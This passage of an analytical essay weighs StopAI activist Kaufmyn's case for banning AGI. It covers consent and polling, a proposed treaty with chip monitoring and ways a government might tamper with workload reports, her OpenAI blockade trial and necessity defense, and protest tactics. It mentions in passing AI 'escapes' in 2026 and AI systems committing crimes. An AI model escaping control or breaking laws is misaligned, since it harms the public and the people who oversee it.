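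A ban on AGI would also fail to prevent a good deal of the job loss that worries Kaufmyn, because a system that only drives trucks or answers customers' calls could put many people out of work without being generally intelligent. StopAI's remedy, a vote within each profession, would protect workers but exclude everyone else affected by the decision. Radiologists could vote to reject a program that reads scans more accurately than they do, and their patients would have no say.

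### Consent and the polls

Kaufmyn's complaint about consent is mainly a charge against executives. She said from jail that the heads of AI companies know their work is "a risk to all of humanity" and do it anyway "because they don't care." The claim that they know the risk has good support. As Leahy pointed out on Democracy Now!, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

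The charge of indifference is weaker. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would also stop, and in February Amodei said he favored trying to slow down on similar terms, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Such remarks are easy to make, but they are at least as consistent with being caught in a race as with not caring. Kaufmyn also said that executives think they will upload themselves and become immortal. She offered no evidence for this, but her argument doesn't depend on it, because if a company may not impose a risk of death on strangers without their agreement, its motive makes no difference.

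AI companies' promises to stop have not settled whether a ban is needed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to halt or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This criticism is too harsh if some labs did pause briefly this year, as Yampolskiy thinks, but the companies themselves chose when to resume.

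Nobody gets individual consent for every risk they impose. Airlines fly over houses without asking the owners, and if everyone had to agree, one person could ground every plane. Democracies usually handle this by letting elected governments set limits for everyone. By that standard, Americans could consent to AGI through Congress, and the ban would then end. But people in Kenya or Brazil would bear the risk too, and they can't vote in American elections. Sanders says that people throughout the world must decide, but he doesn't explain how. Consent also requires some idea of the risk, and expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from around 1% to above 99%, so it is hard to see what anyone would be agreeing to.

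Stop AI claims that the public has already answered, and tells governments to "just listen to the people's expressed will." It relies on 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulating AI. In those polls, 82% of Americans didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves and 72% wanted development to slow down. In September 2023, 63% chose the answer "Yes, regulators should aim to actively prevent AI superintelligence." Stop AI overstates these results when it says they show that a majority wants AI development to stop. People who want a slower pace have not asked for a halt, and respondents to the superintelligence question were not asked whether the prevention should last forever or whether every model as capable as GPT-4 should be destroyed.

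PauseAI reports similar support for its own demand, 64% to 69% of Americans. Like the 2023 figures, these predate the escapes of 2026. Politicians seem to think opinion has since moved further against the companies. According to Reason, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against only recursive self-improvement in November 2026 and thought it might attract Republicans.

StopAI can't base its case for a permanent ban on polls, whatever newer ones find. If 63% support for preventing superintelligence is a reason to prevent it, the same level of support for building it would be a reason to allow it. StopAI would presumably still object, because its real reason for a ban is its belief that AGI would kill everyone. Consent gives a further reason to people who aren't sure of that, because even if they think the risk is small, they can deny that a few companies are entitled to take it for everyone else.

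### The harms Kaufmyn sees already

Kaufmyn spent much of the statement on harms she says AI is causing now. She said AI fuels surveillance and what she called the genocide in Gaza, where Israel used a system known as "Where's Daddy?" to hunt Palestinians down in their homes. She also said AI is causing suicides, homicides and mass shootings. She gave no evidence in the short recording, and some of these claims are much harder to prove than others. Documents or witnesses could show that an army used a particular targeting program. Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide would require evidence that the person would probably have lived without it, and a record of troubling conversations doesn't establish that.

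Even if all of this is true, a law against AI smarter than humans would not cover most of these systems. A program that tracks when a person goes home needs location data and a list of names, but not general intelligence. Today's chatbots are more general, but they fall short of AGI as StopAI defines it, so a company could keep selling them under the ban.

StopAI's separate list of bans on current harms would address more of them, since it covers mass surveillance and would take chatbots off the market. It would also ban AI in fields where biased training data makes it do more harm than good, such as insurance claims. The list does not mention military targeting. The cap on computing power might cover some targeting systems, but an American law would not bind the Israeli army.

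The existing harms are relevant to AGI mainly as evidence about the people who would control it. If companies and governments have already used weaker systems to spy on people and kill them, nobody should expect them to be careful with a stronger one. That is a fair inference from Kaufmyn's premises, but it creates a difficulty for her because governments would have to enforce the ban.

### Rival states, inspections and government power

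President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States leads China by a lot. (He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.) On this view, an American ban would hand the lead to China. Stop AI replies that the leading companies are American, so activists have to stop them first. It would then help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully, and says its members should be prepared to die doing so. The group admits that it may not succeed. It also cites a 2023 poll in which 67% of Americans would restrict the power of AI models even at the risk of falling behind China. The poll shows some willingness among Americans to take that risk, but their willingness wouldn't make China stop.

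PauseAI takes the problem more seriously. It thinks the United States could begin alone, but that the pause must become global because no country will hold back for long while its rivals keep training AI models. The Sanders–Casar bill would also start in the United States and direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

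Whether a rival government would join a ban depends on whether it thinks superintelligence can be controlled. A government that expects the winner to control it has a reason to build it whatever its rival does. But if both governments expect it to escape anyone's control and kill them, neither gains by cheating. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, makes this point in a talk on a possible treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). He argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. One government confident of its own engineers would be enough to restart the race, and Scher concedes that AI is not yet universally seen as dangerous.

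Even governments that agreed would want to check on each other. Scher's draft treaty sets up an international body modeled on the nuclear inspectorate. Countries would move their AI chips into facilities the body could monitor, and it would track new chips as they left the factory. He thinks about three factories in the world make the crucial part. Large data centers are hard to hide because one H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much power as an average home, and a center with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. The treaty would exempt gaming hardware and apply only to the equivalent of eight or more H100s, eight of which cost $200,000 to $300,000.

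That threshold looks sensible for very large training runs, and a treaty might plausibly enforce it. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so eight of them would need about a century to reach 10²⁵. But an ordinary laptop can reach StopAI's eventual cap of 10¹² operations in seconds, so enforcing that cap would require inspectors to monitor almost everyone's home computers as well as data centers.

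Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Scher describes three possible methods:

- Chips could report their own workloads, though a government that owned them might tamper with the reports.
- Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hamper large training runs, in which chips constantly exchange updates, but have little effect on running a finished model.
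- Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.

As Scher says, all three are at an early stage. The treaty would also restrict AI research, because better algorithms would let countries do more with the chips they kept, and he calls verifying that restriction one of the plan's weak points. He compares the plan with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But the market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. A sales figure and a company's market value aren't directly comparable, but the industry with a reason to resist is plainly much larger this time.

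A government with these powers could abuse them. It would know where every large collection of chips was and decide which research was legal, and it might secretly exempt its own military. In *Pause World*, Elmore expects a treaty to make AI more democratic. She argues that a body like the United Nations would give democratic countries a say, and that even a deal between Washington and Beijing would represent more of humanity than the present race does. That is true if the alternative is a few companies answerable to their shareholders, but people don't necessarily control the government that represents them, especially in China.

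Supporters of a ban can better answer concerns about government power if the ban is complete. A government that only stops others from building AGI has no AGI to use against its citizens, and its new powers, though considerable, are limited to inspection and enforcement. A licensing system is more worrying. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, once the pause ended, officials would choose which companies could build advanced AI, and those companies would have both the technology and a reason to stay on good terms with the officials. Kaufmyn sees the campaign as a fight against corporate power and fascism, so on this point StopAI's complete ban suits her aims better than the bill, provided that governments also obey the ban.

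## The duty to act, the OpenAI blockade and the trial

No government has banned AGI, so Kaufmyn thinks ordinary people have to step in. At the press conference in November 2025, just after her warning about extinction, she asked her listeners to imagine believing it too: "what would you do?" Her own answer, which KQED reported, was that she and her co-defendants had decided "with heavy hearts and fear" to do everything they could. Written out, the argument goes like this:

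1. There is a credible risk that AI will kill everyone within a few years.
2. Anyone who believes this ought to do everything they can, short of violence, to prevent it.
3. Blocking OpenAI's doors helps to prevent it.
4. So people who believe in the risk ought to block the doors, or do something at least as useful.

Kaufmyn's question is hard to answer with "nothing", but it is only about what follows from a belief, and someone with a sincere but false belief would feel the same duty. She doesn't need certainty, though. If a blockade lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it saves eight lives on average, since about eight billion people are alive, and that is well worth a week or two in jail. But if the blockade annoys enough people to raise the chance by one in a billion, eight more people die on average. The size of the danger makes the effect of a blockade matter a great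 deal, but it doesn't determine whether that effect is good or bad. Kaufmyn leaves the third step unstated, and many people who share her fear reject it.

Ruling out violence also needs a reason, because "everything we can" would otherwise include it. David Krueger, speaking before Kaufmyn's trial, urged nonviolent action but said AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", and most people think someone in that position may use force. Stop AI promises in its Proposal never to turn violent and gives a practical reason, that violence won't work. Anyone who came to think violence would work could discard that reason, so a plain moral rule against hurting people would be sturdier.

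### Stopping OpenAI or warning the public

A blockade could be justified because it directly keeps a company from doing dangerous work, or because it alerts other people to the danger. StopAI's founders used both arguments. On the day of the blockade, Kirchner said through a bullhorn that the protesters would "try to prevent them from building that AGI system." Nine months later, Reichstadter defended the group's actions by saying they had "gotten attention around the world."

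Kaufmyn mostly talks about warning people. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that she was willing to go to jail to "sound the alarm". Before the trial, she told Gazetteer SF that she was "just focused on getting the message out." In her statement from jail, she urged people to learn what tech executives are doing "and stop them", but didn't say how.

The case for direct prevention is weak. OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday, and even on a weekday its staff could have worked from home while models trained in distant data centers. Its rivals would have carried on. Stop AI claims in the Proposal that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers. That would work only if the authorities kept letting the group come back, but a judge barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises, and he went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly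 ignoring the order.

The blockade makes more sense as a warning, and then it doesn't matter that the office was empty. But breaking the law then has to attract attention that a lawful protest would not. Kaufmyn's case gives some evidence that it can. One news outlet came to the press conference before her trial, whereas outlets in Britain and Israel and a national American news program covered her jail term. This doesn't show whether the coverage persuaded anyone.

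### The blockade and the trial

On February 22, 2025, Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front door on Third Street and locked it. He, Kaufmyn and others then sat down in front of the door. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), OpenAI called 911 and asked to have the protesters removed. Police told them they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them.

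Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner never denied blocking the doors. They wanted a trial to publicize their cause, and StopAI said it would be the first time anyone had asked "a jury of normal people" about the threat of extinction. In November 2025, the defense subpoenaed Altman to testify. His lawyers asked the court to throw the subpoena out. Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge, and the court quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it when her trial opened in June 2026, after several delays. She was the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco.

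Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert for the defense. Gazetteer SF reported his appearance but not what he told the jury. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) covered his warning that the race among AI companies could end in human extinction. Russell also testified that year in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to SecurityWeek, he said there that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was threatening humanity, although the judge had told the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers. He probably gave a similar warning at Kaufmyn's trial, but neither statement comes from his testimony there.

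The jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The section of California's penal code behind the last charge also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after an order to leave, and the district attorney's account describes a sit-in rather than a riot. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that Russell's testimony had led her to expect a different result, and that the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans."

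Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert afterwards dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues." She may have meant that the law behind the charge exempts activity protected by the state or federal constitution. Democracy Now! still listed the charge when Kaufmyn was in jail two months later, so reporters may have missed the dismissal or confused the charge with the similar one for trespass. If Mishaan is right, three convictions remain.

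Kaufmyn could have received up to a year in jail and had expected about 30 days. The judge gave her 14 days, of which she had to serve about seven because each day in custody counted as two. She began serving her sentence on August 14. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, an order Mishaan planned to challenge.

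Kaufmyn was the first person jailed for protesting AI only if "jailed" means serving a sentence after a conviction. Reichstadter was in the same county jail in December 2025, when KQED reported that he was being held without bond.

### Whether necessity could excuse the blockade

Mishaan planned to argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. StopAI had intended to use this defense since at least October 2024 and hoped that a win would leave the group free to keep blocking AI companies' doors. That was too optimistic, because an acquittal in one trial doesn't bind the next jury.

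The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) contains the standard instruction that judges read to juries. The defendant has to prove six things. The wording of the last one here follows *People v. Kearns*, a 1997 case quoted in Alexi's *What is the test for the defense of necessity?*

1. **The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm.** Extinction is plainly significant. But Kaufmyn put it one to three years away, and courts usually mean something much closer by an emergency. StopAI planned to point to harms that AI was already causing as well, which are more immediate but harder to prevent by locking one company's door.
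2. **There was no adequate legal alternative.** This is probably fatal. The police offered the protesters an alternative a few feet away, and they could also have lobbied legislators. Kaufmyn could reply that legal protest had failed, but StopAI was less than 14 months old at the time and had hardly exhausted it.
3. **The act did not create a greater danger than the one avoided.** Kaufmyn should win this easily if the jury accepts that the danger from AI is real. A chain on the door of a closed office is a minor hazard.
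4. **The defendant actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm.** Nobody seems to doubt that Kaufmyn fears extinction. It is less clear that she thought a Saturday sit-in was necessary to prevent it, since she usually describes it as a warning.
5. **A reasonable person would have believed the same.** Russell could help to show that fear of AI is reasonable. His expertise in AI doesn't extend to whether chaining a door reduces the danger.
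6. **The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.** Kaufmyn has no known part in building advanced AI.

A jury considers these points only if the judge finds that the defendant has offered enough evidence. In *People v. Trujeque* (2015), excerpted by Alexi, California's supreme court said that the defendant must offer evidence of an emergency and of imminent harm. A judge can refuse the jury instruction solely because the defendant had a legal alternative, as Lexplug's *People v. Miceli* explains. The defendant in that case had one and failed to show that complaining to the police would have been futile.

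Federal courts have a similar rule. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)* requires evidence for every element of the defense, although the judge must view that evidence in the way most favorable to the defendant. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the same court ruled out the defense for indirect civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law they don't object to in order to oppose something else. Kaufmyn does not object to trespass laws, so that ruling would have covered her in a federal court. It did not bind Begert, but it is hard to refute the court's reasoning that protesters always have a legal alternative because Congress can always change a policy.

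Neither the district attorney nor Gazetteer SF reported whether Begert gave Kaufmyn's jury the necessity instruction. Russell's appearance suggests that Begert allowed some evidence for the defense, since an AI expert would have little to contribute to an ordinary trespass case. But a judge can hear such evidence and still find it insufficient to justify the instruction. The verdict doesn't show whether the jurors received it. If they did, they found that Kaufmyn had failed to prove at least one element of the defense, possibly the lack of a legal alternative rather than the danger. If they didn't, they were never asked whether necessity justified the blockade, which StopAI had wanted a jury to decide.

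### Who should be prosecuted

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the notion that protesters "can endanger public safety as a means to an end." A chained door can trap people in a fire, but her office did not say in its press release whom the blockade endangered. Jenkins could make a better argument from equal treatment. Opponents of abortion or vaccines may also sincerely believe that they are saving lives, and a court that excused Kaufmyn because of her sincerity would have to excuse them too.

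In October 2026, Kaufmyn replied that prosecutors should prosecute the AI companies instead. This is a weak legal argument, because OpenAI's guilt would not by itself make the blockade lawful, and there is no law against building AGI for a district attorney to enforce. Leahy told Democracy Now! that AI systems have committed federal crimes, but he added that their developers never intended them, and county prosecutors don't handle federal crimes. Kaufmyn's reply is better as a complaint about priorities. A city jailed a 69-year-old over a chain on a door, while executives who have publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction can legally keep taking it unless a legislature forbids it.

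### Twelve million people

StopAI plans to win over legislators by getting 3.5% of the population, about 12 million people in the United States, to take part in peaceful protest. About 20 people attended each of Kaufmyn's press conferences before the trial and after the sentencing.

The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who compared violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often, and in the original data none failed if active participation peaked at 3.5% of the population or more. But Chenoweth studied campaigns to overthrow governments or win territorial independence, not campaigns to change a law. Stop AI treats its own campaign as comparable by calling the American government tyrannical because it "refuse[s] to protect us against the harms of AI." This is a stretch, especially since the group says in the same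 passage that it wants amicable relations with officials.

Chenoweth has since warned against treating 3.5% as an iron law. Bahrain's 2011 uprising passed the threshold and failed. The research also doesn't show that reaching the threshold causes success, because a cause that can bring out millions of people probably already has wide support, including among officials and police. But many of the successful campaigns never reached 3.5%, so Stop AI might not need 12 million people, though it would still need far more than 20. Stop AI says polls make the goal seem possible, but answering a pollster takes much less commitment than joining a protest.

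Stop AI also cites Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and company entrances. It says the group needed far less than 1% of the population to pressure Parliament into ending new oil and gas licenses. Britain did change its policy, but only after the Labour Party had promised to do so and won the 2024 election. Just Stop Oil may have helped put the issue on the agenda, though it's hard to know how much. Refusing new licenses while existing fields keep producing is also a much smaller demand than destroying every model as capable as GPT-4.

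A larger protest in March 2026 suggests that StopAI may do better as part of a coalition. StopAI joined a campaign called Stop the AI Race in a march on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Futurism reported that the campaign's organizer, Michaël Trazzi, called the march "the biggest AI safety protest in US history".

### Kirchner and the attack on Altman's home

A group that tells people they may soon die has to worry about how some of them will react. When Kirchner disappeared in November 2025, after allegedly assaulting Hall, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that he was threatening to go to its San Francisco offices and "murder people", according to Goldman. A judge issued a warrant for him the same day because he had missed a hearing in the blockade case. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn used the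 livestream to ask him to get in touch, saying that the group was worried about him and that "we can all learn from our past mistakes."

On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's San Francisco home. Police suspect Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old who also allegedly tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. StopAI and PauseAI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. StopAI said he had once joined its public online forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would. PauseAI found 34 messages from him on its own server and said none explicitly called for violence.

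Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody tells them to be violent. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it would be wrong to blame violent acts on the mere existence of protest groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can make extremism worse. Both could be right. StopAI's rules seem to have worked on its forum, and Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, argues that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do." But Kaufmyn's question about what anyone would do leaves listeners to answer for themselves, and a few frightened people may choose violence. StopAI would reduce that risk if it always gave its own answer along with the question and offered reasons for nonviolence beyond its effectiveness.

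### Drastic measures and City Hall

Many people who fear AI as much as Kaufmyn does don't want to break the law. Elmore was on her way to lobby Congress when she heard about the firebombing, and she described her work to Goldman as "democratic change through democratic means." Hunger strikes are legal but are also disputed. UnHerd (2026) reports that Reichstadter's 30-day fast in 2025 drew coverage from several publications but no response from Anthropic. Some AI safety advocates objected that such protests mainly reach people who already agree, and that praising one striker might encourage others to harm themselves. Others thought the critics dismissed the tactic too quickly.

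The dispute had returned by December 2026, when 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the same company. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. People can believe that extinction is close and still think that a blockade or a fast would do nothing to prevent it, or would make their cause look unreasonable to the legislators they need. Kaufmyn might instead see the gap as a failure of nerve.

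Kaufmyn has moved closer to the lawful approach. StopAI has begun demonstrating at City Hall, and she hopes to persuade the whole Board of Supervisors. San Francisco can't impose a national ban, let alone a global one, and a company that disliked a local law could leave. But the board could pass a resolution asking Congress to act. That would take the votes of six of its 11 members, which is a more realistic target than 12 million protesters.
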